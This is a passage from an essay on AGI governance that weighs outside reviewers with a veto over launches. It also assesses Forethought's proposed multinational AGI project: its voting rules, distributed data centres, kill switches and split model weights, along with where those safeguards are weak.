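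A closed project could do something similar by showing everything to a few vetted reviewers and nothing to the public. Six more people would add little to the risk of a leak in a company with thousands of employees, but more in a project where only a handful of people may know the central ideas. Reviewers also need some power, because Dai's reckless team would be no safer if METR told it to stop and it carried on. But Yudkowsky's highest standard for command rules out a local authority that could overturn the project's decisions. The project could let reviewers stop a launch but not order one or publish the system, which would provide a check while protecting its safety measures from careless outsiders.

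### A project run by several governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to combine a single project with divided control. It sketches a rough design and tentatively favours a US-led coalition of democracies over a purely American project or regulated private companies. Davidson and Hadshar had counted the loss of competition mainly as a drawback, but this paper treats a monopoly on AGI as an advantage because it could make a pause possible, and even a few months' pause could be very valuable.

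The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need permission for any training run outside the project above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level at which MIRI's treaty prohibits training.

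The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, any four could block a major decision. The United States could also block one alone, since the other voters together would have less than half the votes.

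Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If engineers could make it work, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had an AGI.

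Giving several governments a veto over the use of AGI, rather than leaving it with one group, is a more serious answer to the problem of command than a promise to choose good people. A selfish president or chief executive would need several other governments to cooperate, and the design assumes that each of them would insist on safeguards because it feared the others.

The protection is weakest when the AGI is running. Dividing the weights protects a stored copy, but computers have to decrypt the model to run it, and half of those computers would be on American soil. The kill switches would then have to work against a government that might have soldiers in the building. A spy who gained control of a switch could also shut the project down at a critical moment.

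Sharing command could also cause delays. If six governments had to approve a pivotal act, one might leak the plan or stall until a rival finished. The design relies instead on rewards and exclusion. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would be shut out of trade in AI. These terms might persuade a cautious government to stay out of the race, but China could decide to accept exclusion to keep its independence, and the project has no clear way to stop it without force.

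Forethought admits that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent or let competitors overtake it, and that concentrated power would remain a danger. It also thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders believe AI is about to improve extremely quickly. In that case they might have very little time to negotiate the voting rules, build data centres in nine countries and get the kill switches working.
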